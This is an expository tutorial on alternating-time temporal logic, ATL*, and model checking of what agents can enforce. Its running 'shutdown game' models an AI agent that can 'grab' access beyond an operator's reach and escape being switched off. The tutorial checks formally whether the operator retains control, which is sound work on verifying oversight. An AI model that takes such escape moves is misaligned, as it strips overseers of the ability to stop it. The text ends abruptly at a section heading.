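# Alternating-time temporal logic and strategy logic for specifying what an AI agent can enforce

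## Game models and what it means to enforce an outcome

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a formal language for stating what a player or group of players can bring about in a system that others also influence. Its central formula, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ, means that group A has a way of acting that guarantees φ whatever everyone else does. Two richer languages, ATL* and strategy logic, allow more complicated goals and direct statements about strategies. Model checking is a procedure by which a computer decides whether a statement in any of these languages is true in a finite model of the system.

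Computer scientists first wanted statements of this kind for hardware and software that must work in surroundings it does not control, such as a gate controller at a railway crossing or a processor that shares memory with others. These statements also apply to an AI agent and the people who oversee it. We can ask what one player can enforce against the other, such as whether the agent can finish its task against the operator's wishes, or whether the operator can still switch the agent off.

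Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman presented ATL at a conference in 1997 and gave it its final form in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002). Pauly independently developed coalition logic, which covers what a group can guarantee in a single step, in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (1999) and *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002). Enqvist and Goranko (2022), in *The temporal logic of coalitional goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games*, describe ATL as coalition logic with long-run operators added. Jamroga (2015), in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, traces the ambition behind these logics to a 1969 paper by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who wanted a program that could infer in a formal language that a certain strategy would achieve a certain goal.

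### Can it happen, must it happen, can someone make it happen

A condition φ, such as "the task is done", can happen if at least one possible course of events leads to it, and must happen if every possible course of events does. A particular player can guarantee φ if that player can make it happen whatever the others do. Older temporal logics handle possibility and necessity well but cannot express what a particular player can guarantee.

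The simplest of them is linear-time temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 and which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* describes as the most widely used temporal logic in computer science. An LTL formula describes a single run of a system, that is, an infinite sequence of states. It uses four operators:

- Xφ: φ holds at the next step.
- Fφ: φ holds now or at some later step.
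- Gφ: φ holds now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ: ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step until then.

A system satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do, so LTL specifies what must happen. LTL can only be used to test whether φ is possible indirectly, by checking G¬φ. If the check fails, φ holds at some point in some run. However, a longer LTL formula cannot include "φ is possible from here" as a subformula.

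Computation tree logic (CTL) removes that restriction. It treats the future as a tree of branching runs and puts a quantifier in front of each temporal operator, either ∃ ("on some run from here") or ∀ ("on every run from here"). Many textbooks write these as E and A. ∃Fφ means that φ can happen, and ∀Fφ means that it must.

CTL does not express who makes the choices. Jamroga's example is an election in which a voter should be able to vote and also able to abstain. The natural CTL version is ∃F voted ∧ ∃G ¬voted, which is true when the voter votes on some run and never votes on another. But that formula would also be true if an official at the door decided who got in. Jamroga notes that even CTL*, a more expressive language containing both LTL and CTL, has no formula for the stronger reading, in which the voter decides. In a survey of temporal logics for games, Laroussinie explains that the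 statement needs "some choice of mine" followed by "every choice of theirs", and a quantifier over whole runs cannot separate the two.

Alur and colleagues describe two small systems that have the same possible runs but differ in what the environment can enforce. In both, a process controls a variable x, which starts out false and which the process may at some moment set to true permanently. The environment sets a second variable, y, at every step. In the first system, the environment picks true or false for y without knowing what the process is doing to x in that step. In the second, it may also pick a rule, "same as x" or "opposite of x", which sets y based on the new value of x. From every state, exactly the same next states are possible in both systems, so they have the same tree of futures, and no LTL or CTL formula can tell them apart. But the environment can make sure that x and y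 agree at the next step only in the second system.

Engineers had verified the memory protocol of a machine called Gigamax against a CTL requirement that no processor is ever permanently blocked. Under this requirement, it is always true that the processor eventually reads on some run and eventually writes on some run. Alur and colleagues point out that this holds as long as all the processors could cooperate to let that one through. Replacing "on some run" with "the processor can enforce" gives the guarantee the designers presumably wanted, which is that a processor can get access even if the others don't help.

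### Concurrent game structures

To make "can enforce" precise, the model has to record who controls what. The standard model is the concurrent game structure, which consists of:

- a finite set of players, numbered 1 to k;
- a finite set Q of states;
- a set of propositions (basic facts such as "done"), with a list for each state of those that are true there;
- for each player a and state q, a number dₐ(q) ≥ 1 of moves that a can choose from in q;
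- a transition function δ, which assigns one next state δ(q, j₁, …, jₖ) to each state q and each combination of moves j₁, …, jₖ.

At every step, all players choose a move at the same time, without knowing the others' choices, and the combination of moves determines the next state. Play never ends, so a game that finishes is modelled as repeating its last state forever. Turn-based games are a special case in which only one player has a real choice in each state and every other player has a single idle move. With only one player, the structure reduces to the ordinary state graph on which CTL is interpreted. The model is still in regular use. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (2026), for instance, describes one family of games in both turn-based and simultaneous-move forms.

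*A minimal coalition logic* (2024) isolates three easily overlooked assumptions in this definition and shows how to do without them. The first is that every coalition always has a joint move available. The second is that separate coalitions choose independently, so one group's choice never removes another's options in the same step. The third is that exactly one next state follows once everybody has moved. Because of this last assumption, a modeller who wants to include breakdowns or accidents usually adds an extra player, often called nature, who chooses them.

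A small game with an agent and an operator, the shutdown game, will serve as the running example. It has five states.

| State | True there | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| s0, start | nothing | stop leads to s4; work with wait leads to s1; grab with wait leads to s2 |
| s1, task done | done | wait stays at s1; stop leads to s4 |
| s2, access taken | access | s3, whatever the operator does |
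| s3, access taken and task done | access, done | s3 for ever |
| s4, off | off | s4 for ever |

At s0 the agent chooses between *work* (doing the task as intended) and *grab* (first taking access that puts it beyond the operator's reach). In the same step the operator chooses between *wait* and *stop*. The agent has no more decisions after that. The operator can choose wait or stop in every state, but stop makes a difference only at s0 and s1. The game has twelve transitions, one for each combination of moves in each state: four at s0 and two at each of the other states.

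### Strategies, outcomes and enforcement

A player's strategy is a rule that gives a move for every history, where a history is the finite sequence of states from the start of play to the present. A strategy is memoryless if the move depends only on the current state. In the shutdown game, the operator could use the memoryless strategy "always wait", or a strategy that needs memory, such as "wait at first, then stop once the task has been done for three steps". In both cases the operator sees the full state of the game, but a player who sees only part of it needs a more restrictive definition of strategy.

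A coalition is any set of players who choose their strategies together, and its joint strategy is just one strategy for each member. Nothing in the model explains why they cooperate or what they want; Jamroga leaves preferences out deliberately, in order to study power on its own. Once coalition A has fixed a joint strategy F and play starts at state q, the others can still steer events in various ways. The runs that remain possible form the outcome set, written out(q, F). The meaning of the central formula follows in one line:

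The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true at state q if and only if coalition A has a joint strategy F such that φ holds on every run in out(q, F).

That is what it means for A to enforce φ. In plain ATL, φ must be a single temporal operator applied to a statement about states, and that statement may contain further ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩ formulas. Model checking computes the set of states in a concurrent game structure at which a given formula is true.

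We can do this by hand in the shutdown game. Suppose the agent's strategy is to grab. Two runs from s0 remain possible. If the operator waits, play goes s0, s2, s3, s3 and so on. If the operator stops, it goes s0, s4, s4 and so on, and the task never gets done. Working fails for the same reason, so ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F done is false at s0. If the operator always waits, play settles at s1 when the agent works and at s3 when it grabs. The task gets done on both runs, so the operator can guarantee the result and ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F done is true.

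The same reasoning settles a few more goals, all evaluated at s0:

| Goal | Agent alone | Operator alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| F done | no | yes, by waiting | yes |
| F off | no | yes, by stopping | yes |
| F access | no | no | yes |
| G ¬access | yes, by working | yes, by stopping at once | yes |
| ¬access U done | no | no | yes, by work and wait |

The outcome in the last row, getting the task done without the agent taking access first, is probably the operator's overall goal. Neither player can guarantee it alone. The operator can stop the agent at s0 or let it run, but cannot make it choose work over grab.

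At s2, however, ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off is false and ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩G ¬off is true. ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G ¬off is also true, because from s2 the system stays on whatever anyone does, and any coalition, even the empty one, can trivially "enforce" something inevitable. ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩φ means the same as CTL's "on every run", and ⟨⟨all players⟩⟩φ means the same as "on some run", so ATL contains CTL as a special case. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ therefore doesn't imply that A is responsible for φ or that φ depends on A.

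A true formula means that a suitable strategy exists among all those the player could follow. It does not predict behaviour, because an agent's policy, the one strategy it actually follows, may be different. At s0, for example, the agent can enforce G ¬access but may still grab.

Enforcement is also a demanding standard, because the strategy has to succeed against every possible behaviour of the others, even behaviour that would make no sense for them. Enqvist and Goranko call this a somewhat extreme perspective, since real interactions usually mix competition with cooperation and the other players have goals of their own. That is a fair complaint about analysing a game between reasonable people, but the strictness has a clear benefit for verification. Alur and colleagues explain that if a component, studied on its own, can enforce a goal against an arbitrary environment, it can still enforce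 that goal as part of a larger system. The CTL statement that the goal is possible doesn't guarantee this, because the rest of the system may never cooperate in the way the goal requires.

### When neither side can force the result

When players move at the same time, one side may be unable to enforce φ even though the other side cannot prevent it. In matching pennies, for example, two players each put down a coin at the same moment, heads or tails up. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ.

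Matching pennies can be modelled as a concurrent game structure with a start state, two moves for each player and four possible next states. Let "match" be true in the two states where the coins agree. If player 1's strategy is to play heads, its outcome set includes a run where player 2 plays tails. If the strategy is to play tails, player 2 may play heads. So ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X match is false. ⟨⟨2⟩⟩X ¬match is also false, because player 1 may show whichever side player 2 chooses. Alur and colleagues use this game, though not under its familiar name, to show that if A can enforce φ, the remaining players cannot enforce ¬φ, but if A cannot enforce φ, the others may still be unable to enforce ¬φ. Laroussinie makes the same point with rock-paper-scissors, where no player has a strategy that is sure to win the next round, or even one that is sure to avoid losing it.

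The cause is the order of commitment. To show that a player can enforce an outcome, we must fix that player's strategy first and then let the opponents choose the response that is worst for that player. In matching pennies, whoever commits first loses, and each of the two formulas puts a different player in that position. The difficulty disappears if the players take turns and can see each other's moves. If player 1 puts the coin down first, player 2 can look at it and force a mismatch. Turn-based games of the kind ATL describes are determined, meaning that either a coalition can enforce φ or the players outside it can enforce ¬φ.

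For this reason ATL has a second, dual formula, Aφ, which is short for ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩¬φ and means that A cannot avoid φ. In matching pennies, 2X match is true because player 2 cannot rule out a match, although player 1 cannot guarantee one. When checking an AI agent against its operator, proving that the agent cannot force a bad outcome does not prove that the operator can prevent it. The operator's ability is expressed by a different formula, which has to be checked separately.

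A player who cannot force any particular result may still be able to rule one out. In one of Jamroga's examples, two equally strong robots can push a carriage around a circular track with three positions, 0, 1 and 2. When robot 1 pushes alone, the carriage moves clockwise to the next position, and when robot 2 pushes alone, it moves the other way. If both push or both wait, it stays put. From position 0, robot 1 cannot guarantee that the carriage stays there or that it moves to any other particular position. But robot 1 can keep the carriage away from position 1 forever by waiting whenever the carriage is at 0 and pushing whenever it is at 2.

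The shutdown game is determined even though both players move simultaneously at s0. Stop overrides whatever the agent picked, so the agent's choice matters only if the operator waits, and the agent loses nothing by choosing as though the operator will wait. If the operator instead had to guess the agent's move to stop it, the start of the game would become a round of matching pennies, and neither the agent's escape nor the operator's control would be enforceable.

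## How an ATL formula is checked

A model checker evaluates an ATL formula from the inside out. For example, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off means that the operator never loses the ability to switch the system off. The checker first finds the states where *off* is true. It uses these to find the states where ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off is true, and then uses those to find the states where the whole formula is true. Each stage is a calculation on sets of states, and nearly all of the computation is one operation that determines what agents can enforce in a single step.

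### Syntax and truth conditions

Alur and colleagues build ATL formulas with three rules:

- Every proposition, such as *done*, is a formula.
- If φ and ψ are formulas, so are ¬φ and φ ∨ ψ. Other connectives, such as "and" and "if … then", are abbreviations.
- If φ and ψ are formulas and A is a coalition, then ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ U ψ are formulas.

F doesn't need its own rule, because Fφ is short for *true* U φ. A temporal operator must come directly after a coalition, so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩GFφ, which would mean that A can make φ true again and again, is not an ATL formula.

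The third rule can apply to its own results, to any depth. In the railway crossing that Alur and colleagues use as an example, a train can ask to enter a gate, and a controller can grant, deny or delay the request. The following formula is true in every state of their model:

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(outside → ⟨⟨train⟩⟩F(request ∧ ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩F grant ∧ ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G ¬grant))

In words, whenever the train is outside the gate, it can reach a point where it has made a request and the controller alone decides whether to grant it. Neither CTL nor CTL* can express this.

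A coalition formula is true if coalition A has a joint strategy such that every run possible under it satisfies the temporal condition. A run λ satisfies φ U ψ if there is some i ≥ 0 such that ψ is true at λ[i] and φ is true at λ[j] for every j < i, where λ[i] is the state of the run after i steps.

Because i can be 0, ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F done is true at s1 of the shutdown game even if the operator stops the system in the next step. The value of i may also differ between runs.

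The two CTL quantifiers are the extreme cases. The empty coalition has no moves to fix, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ means "on every run". All players together can pick out any single run the game allows, so ⟨⟨all players⟩⟩ means "on some run". In a game with three players, ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ is a stronger requirement than "on some run", because player 3's moves may prevent the outcome.

In LTL, Gφ abbreviates ¬F¬φ. ATL needs a separate rule for G because its grammar does not allow a negation between the coalition and F, and moving the negation to the front changes the meaning. The formula ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩F¬φ means only that A has no way to make φ fail at some point, which is the dual formula ⟦A⟧Gφ. Likewise, ⟦A⟧Fφ is short for ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩G¬φ. For example, ⟦agent⟧F off is false at s2 but true at s0, where the agent has no strategy that is sure to keep the system on.

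U has a dual too, but *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby, 2008) proves that the three rules cannot express it. CTL can express it using "always" and "until", because "some run satisfies Φ or Ψ" splits into "some run satisfies Φ" or "some run satisfies Ψ". Enforcement does not split in this way, because an agent may be able to enforce "Φ or Ψ" without being able to enforce either one alone. By working at s0, the agent makes sure that the next state is s1 or s4, so ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩X(done ∨ off) is true at s0, although ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩X done and ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩X off are both false. The paper therefore adds an operator R, "release", which makes formulas no harder to check. The formula φ R ψ means that ψ holds up to and including the first moment when φ holds, or for ever if φ never does.

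### The controllable predecessor

The one-step operation at the heart of the algorithm takes a coalition A and a set of states S, and returns the controllable predecessor of S:

CPre(A, S) = the states where A has a joint move such that, whatever the others choose, the next state is in S.

The name "controllable predecessor" comes from control theory. If S is the set of states where φ is true, then CPre(A, S) is the set of states where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ is true. As in the definition of enforcement, A chooses its actions first, and the other agents may then respond in the worst way for A.

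In the shutdown game, let S contain only s4, the state where the system is off. The operator can force play into s4 from s0 and s1 by choosing stop, and play never leaves s4, so CPre(operator, {s4}) = {s0, s1, s4}. The agent cannot force a shutdown from s0 or s1, because the operator may wait, so CPre(agent, {s4}) = {s4}. For the empty coalition, CPre(∅, S) contains the states whose possible next states all lie in S.

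CTL model checking uses only ordinary predecessors, the states with at least one transition into S. Alur and colleagues note that their algorithm has the same control structure as the standard CTL algorithm but uses CPre instead of ordinary predecessors.

### Growing a set for F and shrinking one for G

To find where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fφ is true, the checker starts with the states where φ is true. It adds the controllable predecessor of that set, which contains the states from which A can force play into the set in one step. It repeats this step with the enlarged set until a pass adds no new states.

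For ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F done, the starting set is {s1, s3}. The first pass adds s2, since play always moves from s2 to s3. The second pass adds neither s0 nor s4, because play never leaves s4, and at s0 both *work* and *grab* lead to s4 if the operator stops. The set therefore stops growing at {s1, s2, s3}, so the formula is true in those three states and false at s0.

For ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off, the starting set is {s4}, and the first pass adds s0 and s1. The second pass adds nothing, because s2 leads only to s3 and s3 only to itself. The formula is true at s0, s1 and s4.

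To check ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ, the checker starts with all the states where φ is true and removes those from which A cannot force the next state to be in the set. Each removal can make other states fail this test, so the checker repeats this step until the set stops shrinking.

To evaluate ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off, the algorithm treats the inner formula as a proposition that is true at s0, s1 and s4. Since the coalition is empty, a state stays in this set only if all its possible next states are also in the set. This removes s0, because *grab* with *wait* leads to s2, where the operator can no longer switch the system off. The remaining set, {s1, s4}, doesn't change on further checks, so the formula is false at s0.

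Now suppose the designer deletes *grab* from the agent's moves at s0, which reduces the game from twelve transitions to ten. The inner formula is still true at s0, s1 and s4. Although s2 and s3 remain in the model, play from s0 can now reach only s1 and s4, so the first pass removes nothing and the formula is true at s0.

| Formula | Starting set | After one pass | Final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F done | s1, s3 | s1, s2, s3 | s1, s2, s3 |
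| ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off | s4 | s0, s1, s4 | s0, s1, s4 |
| ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off | s0, s1, s4 | s1, s4 | s1, s4 |
| The same formula, without *grab* | s0, s1, s4 | s0, s1, s4 | s0, s1, s4 |

The choice of outer coalition changes what the formula requires. With *grab* still in the game, ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩G⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off is true at s0 because the agent can choose *work*. Replacing ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ with ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ gives a formula that requires the operator to keep the off switch whatever the agent does.

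The checker handles ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ U ψ as it handles F, starting with the states where ψ is true, but it adds a controllable predecessor only if φ is true there. For example, ¬access U done is the goal of getting the task done without the agent first taking access. The starting set is {s1, s3}. When the agent and the operator act together, the checker adds s0, because *work* with *wait* leads to s1. State s2 also leads into the set, but the checker doesn't add it because *access* is true there. For the operator alone, the checker doesn't add s0, since the agent may choose *grab* when the operator chooses *wait*.

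Both procedures solve an equation. Bulling, Dix and Jamroga, in *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability*, give the two underlying equivalences:

- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ ↔ φ ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ U ψ ↔ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ U ψ)

The set of states where the formula is true appears on both sides of the equation, so it is a fixed point, meaning that applying the right-hand side to the set gives the same set back. Such an equation can have several solutions. For ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F done, the set of all five states is also a solution, but it wrongly includes s4. The equation allows this because play from s4 can always move to a state in the set, even though the task never gets done. The correct solution for F and U is therefore the smallest one. For G it is the largest, because the empty set always solves the equation for G.

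Jamroga and Penczek, in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the standard way to find the smallest and largest solutions. The computation starts from the empty set for the smallest and from the set of all states for the largest, then applies the right-hand side of the equation repeatedly. In a finite game it must end, because every pass except the last adds or removes at least one state, but in a game with infinitely many states it may not. *Towards Efficient Controller Synthesis Techniques for Logical LTL Games* (2023) applies the version that starts from all states to games described by logical constraints, where the computation can run forever.

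### Why the coalition needs no memory

The algorithm does not track the history of play, although a strategy may depend on all of it. The algorithm is still correct because, under perfect information, any coalition that can enforce an ATL goal can do so with a memoryless strategy.

For F, each state in the final set has a rank, the number of the pass in which it joined. States where φ is true have rank 0. Any other state joined because A has a joint move there that leads to a lower rank whatever the others do. If A plays that move in each such state, the rank falls at every step until it reaches 0. For G, every surviving state has a joint move that keeps play inside the set whatever the others do, so A can keep play there for ever by making the move for each state it reaches.

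Memory cannot help A at a state that never joined the set, because every joint move of A there leaves the others at least one reply that keeps play outside the set. Whatever strategy A picks, with or without memory, the others can keep making such replies, so its outcome set contains a run that never reaches φ. The argument for G is similar, because at a removed state the others always have a reply that leads closer to a state where φ is false.

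In a turn-based game, the replies that keep play outside the set form a strategy for the opponents. *Games on Graphs* (2024) uses this construction to prove that turn-based reachability games are determined. In a concurrent game, the reply may depend on a move that A makes at the same time, as in matching pennies, so the opponents may have no such strategy.

The checker can therefore return a strategy along with its verdict. For ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off, the strategy is to stop at s0 and s1. Alur and colleagues observe that checking whether a controller can enforce G safe amounts to building the controller, and that a table that lists a move for each state is enough to implement it. Such a table is enough because ATL's grammar restricts how temporal conditions can be combined. With objectives that combine several of them, a coalition may have to make different moves in the same state at different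 times.

### Linear time, measured in transitions

Alur and colleagues prove that a checker can evaluate an ATL formula in time O(m·ℓ), where m is the number of transitions and ℓ is the length of the formula. Doubling either one at most roughly doubles the work. The formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off has length five as Bulling and colleagues count it, so with twelve transitions m·ℓ is 60.

The factor ℓ comes from handling each part of the formula once. Keeping the other factor to m is harder, because the loops described above may need as many passes as there are states, and a naive program would check every transition in every pass. To avoid this, Alur and colleagues first turn the concurrent game into a two-player, turn-based game. For each joint move that A can make in a state, they insert an extra state. A chooses the extra state, and the opponents then choose where play goes from there,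 so A still commits first, as enforcement requires. If A is the operator, the shutdown game grows from five states to fifteen.

In the turn-based game, the checker can process each transition only once. *Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) describes how to do this with a counter for each state. For a state where the opponents choose, the counter can record how many outgoing transitions don't yet lead into the growing set. Whenever a state joins the set, the checker follows its incoming transitions back and lowers the counters of the states they come from. When a counter reaches zero, the opponents can no longer avoid the set from that state, so it joins too. When the checker tests whether the agent can enforce F done, the extra state for *work* at s0 has two outgoing transitions. Its counter drops for the transition to s1 but never for the one to s4, so s0 stays out of the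 set.

ATL checking is also P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, even for a single fixed formula on turn-based games. CTL checking has the same O(m·ℓ) bound, but for a fixed formula it needs very little memory because it reduces to checking whether a path exists in a graph. ATL checking has to handle choices by both sides along the path.

### The catch in the linear bound

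The number of transitions can be far larger than the number of states. An ordinary state graph with n states has at most n² transitions. According to Bulling and colleagues, a concurrent game with n states and k players who have d moves each has about n·dᵏ. For example, a game with five states and twenty players who have two moves each has more than five million transitions.

The number of states is usually a problem as well. Engineers usually write a program or a set of rules over variables rather than list states one by one, and thirty yes/no variables already give about a billion states. Alur and colleagues note in a footnote to their linear-time result that the number of states is typically exponential in the size of the system description. Bulling and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number n is prime by trial division, which takes about √n divisions. That number is small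 relative to n but exponential in the number of digits in n.

The same footnote also gives a warning specific to games, that even a single step can be hard to compute when the description uses Boolean variables. Checking whether some next state satisfies φ is in NP, and checking whether every next state does is in co-NP. But computing ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ may require PSPACE or even NEXPTIME, with as few as two players. PSPACE problems can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly in exponential time. For a NEXPTIME problem, just verifying a proposed solution can take exponential time.

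The difficulty of computing CPre(A, S) depends on how the description encodes the players' choices. In one common format, each state has a list of if-then rules such as "if player 1 chooses move 2 and player 3 doesn't choose move 1, go to state q". Deciding whether a state belongs to CPre(A, S) then means deciding whether A has a choice that makes a Boolean formula true for every choice by the others. Laroussinie and colleagues showed that checking a whole ATL formula is complete for the class Δ₃ᴾ when the description uses this format. Problems in this class can be solved in polynomial time if a subroutine can instantly answer whether there is a choice that works against every reply. No known algorithm answers such questions in polynomial time.

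Their result also corrected an earlier proof by Jamroga and Dix, which had placed the problem in a lower complexity class. The earlier proof mishandled negation by assuming that if A cannot enforce φ, the other players can enforce ¬φ. That assumption fails in concurrent games.

Checkers can save time and memory in practice by storing a set of states as a Boolean expression instead of a list, and by computing CPre directly on these expressions. Alur and colleagues describe this method, and the tool Mocha implements it. The expressions are often compact, but the worst case is still exponential.

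### Fairness assumptions

Sometimes the only reason a player can't enforce a goal is that another player might stall for ever. At the railway crossing, ⟨⟨train⟩⟩F inside is false when the train is outside, because the controller may deny or delay every request. A designer who wants to assume that the controller won't do this can use Fair ATL, a variant that Alur and colleagues define. It lets the designer mark certain moves of a player and ignore runs in which the player neglects those moves for ever.

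The fairness assumption can be weak or strong. Weak fairness requires a player to take a marked move infinitely often if the move is available at every step from some point on. Strong fairness requires this whenever the move is available infinitely often, even with gaps. In the railway example, if the marked move is granting a request, the train can enforce getting in under strong fairness by asking repeatedly. It can't do so under weak fairness, because the controller can deny every request. Each denial sends the train back outside, where there is no request to grant, so the marked move never stays available and the run still counts as weakly fair.

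Fairness assumptions make checking slower, and coalitions may need memory again. With w weak fairness constraints, checking takes O(m²·w³·ℓ) time, which is still polynomial. It is faster in the special case where a scheduler picks which player moves next and the only assumption is that no player is passed over forever. The checker then solves Büchi games, in which one side tries to visit a target set infinitely often. Alur and colleagues solve these in time proportional to the number of states times the number of transitions, and *An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games* (2011) later reduced this to the square of the number of states. Strong fairness makes the problem PSPACE-complete. The best time bound that Alur and colleagues give for it is exponential in the number of constraints, but polynomial if that number is fixed.

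## ATL* and objectives that combine several conditions

An ATL formula gives a coalition one temporal goal at a time, which hides conflicts between goals. Suppose an agent has one unit of budget, which it can save, spend on *a* or spend on *b*. Nobody else has a choice.

| State | True there | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| t0, unit unspent | request | saving stays at t0; buying *a* leads to t1; buying *b* leads to t2 |
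| t1 | a | t3 |
| t2 | b | t3 |
| t3, unit spent | request | t3 for ever |

At t0, ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F a and ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F b are both true, but ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩(F a ∧ F b) is false. The agent may use a different strategy for each of the first two formulas. The third formula requires a single strategy that reaches both goals, and the budget is too small for that.

### Separate and joint ability

If we describe an agent's power by listing each goal it can force separately, we miss this difference. An agent with two units of budget would have the same list as the agent with one, although it could get twice as much.

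If *a* and *b* are both harmful, the separate formulas are enough to cause concern, because the agent can do damage by forcing either one. If we rely on a player to do two things, we need the joint formula. In the shutdown game, the operator can get the task done by waiting (F done) or turn the agent off by stopping (F off), but it can't guarantee both, so ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩(F done ∧ F off) is false at s0. If the operator stops at once, the task never gets done, and if it waits, the agent may grab access and stay on forever. Without the *grab* move, the joint formula is true, since the operator can wait at s0 and stop at s1.

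The conflict arises because one player has to achieve both goals. If one player can force *a* and another can force *b*, together they can always force both. When each follows its own strategy, every run that remains possible satisfies both goals.

### Syntax and semantics of ATL*

ATL* lets a coalition's objective be any LTL formula. Alur and colleagues define it with two kinds of formula. State formulas are true or false at a state:

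- Every proposition is a state formula.
- If φ and χ are state formulas, so are ¬φ and φ ∨ χ.
- If ψ is a path formula and A is a coalition, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is a state formula.

Path formulas are true or false on a run:

- Every state formula is a path formula, and it holds on a run if it is true at the run's first state.
- If ψ and θ are path formulas, so are ¬ψ, ψ ∨ θ, Xψ and ψ U θ.

Xψ holds on a run if ψ holds on the run without its first state. ψ U θ holds if there is a step i such that θ holds on the rest of the run from i, and ψ holds on the rest of the run from every earlier step. The truth condition for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is the same as in ATL.

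Unlike ATL, ATL* allows negation between a coalition and a temporal operator, so Gψ is short for ¬F¬ψ. ATL* contains ATL and CTL*. It can also express the fairness assumptions of Fair ATL if the model has propositions that record when a marked move is available and when the player takes it.

The joint goal from the budget game does have an ATL equivalent, though a roundabout one:

⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F((a ∧ ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F b) ∨ (b ∧ ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F a))

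The agent reaches one of the two goals while it can still force the other. Newman and Plummer (2026), in *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic*, recall the more general result that ATL⁺, which allows "and", "or" and "not" between simple goals under one coalition, is no more expressive than ATL with the release operator. The ATL⁺ notation is shorter but harder to check. Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2017), in *Game-theoretic Semantics for ATL+ with Applications to Model Checking*, confirm that checking ATL⁺ is PSPACE-complete, although it stays tractable if formulas can combine only a limited number of goals.

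### A recurring objective

No such rewriting works for goals that must come true again and again. Let *request* mean that someone is asking for *a*. The following ATL* formula means that the agent can make sure every request gets an answer:

⟨⟨agent⟩⟩G(request → F a)

The nearest ATL formula is ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩G(request → ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F a), but it means only that the agent can always remain *able* to answer. In the budget game, this is true at t0 because the agent can save its unit forever and never answer. The ATL* formula is false at t0 because the request at t0 goes unanswered if the agent never spends the unit, and the request at t3 goes unanswered if it does.

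If requests are always present, the objective becomes GF a, "*a* happens infinitely often". Newman and Plummer show that neither ATL nor ATL⁺ can express ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩GF a, so they can't express the request formula either. Goranko and colleagues point to an underlying difference between F a and GF a. Once *a* happens, F a is satisfied regardless of what follows, but any finite stretch of play is compatible with both success and failure of GF a.

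### The algorithm, step by step

Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), in *ATL\*AS*, describe a checking procedure that turns the question into a parity game.

**The checker replaces inner coalition formulas with labels**, starting with the innermost, as it does for ATL. For example, ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩G(request → F(a ∧ ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F b)) is true when the agent can ensure that every request is followed by an answer *a* at a point where the agent can still get *b*. The checker first finds the states where ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F b is true and labels them *can-b*. The objective is then the plain LTL formula G(request → F(a ∧ can-b)).

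The objective can be translated into an automaton that reads the labels of a run's states in order and tracks the objective's status. For the objective G(request → F a), two automaton states are enough, *clear* and *waiting*. The automaton moves to *waiting* when it reads a request without *a*, and back to *clear* when it reads *a*. Each automaton state has a number called its priority, which is 2 for *clear* and 1 for *waiting*. The automaton accepts a run if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. It therefore accepts a run that visits *clear* infinitely often and rejects one that stays in *waiting* forever. Some papers use the lowest recurring priority instead.

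The automaton must be deterministic, so that the labels read so far fix its current state. A nondeterministic automaton may guess what will happen later in the run. That works when the run is given, but in a game the future depends on the opponents, and a guess that is correct for one reply may be wrong for another.

The product of the game and the automaton is a new game in which each position pairs a game state with an automaton state. As in the turn-based conversion for ATL, coalition A commits to its joint move first and the opponents then reply. After each round, both the game and the automaton advance. Each position has the priority of its automaton state.

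In the parity game, the coalition wins a play if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. Solving the game identifies the starting positions from which the coalition has a winning strategy. The coalition can enforce the objective from exactly the corresponding states of the original game.

In the budget game, play starts at (t0, waiting). If the agent saves for ever, only priority 1 recurs. If it buys *a*, play passes once through (t1, clear), with priority 2, and then stays at (t3, waiting), with priority 1. Buying *b* also ends at (t3, waiting). The agent loses in every case. If the budget instead refills after each purchase, so that t1 and t2 lead back to t0, the agent can win by buying *a* every time. Play then alternates between (t0, waiting) and (t1, clear), so priority 2 recurs for ever.

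### Two exponentials

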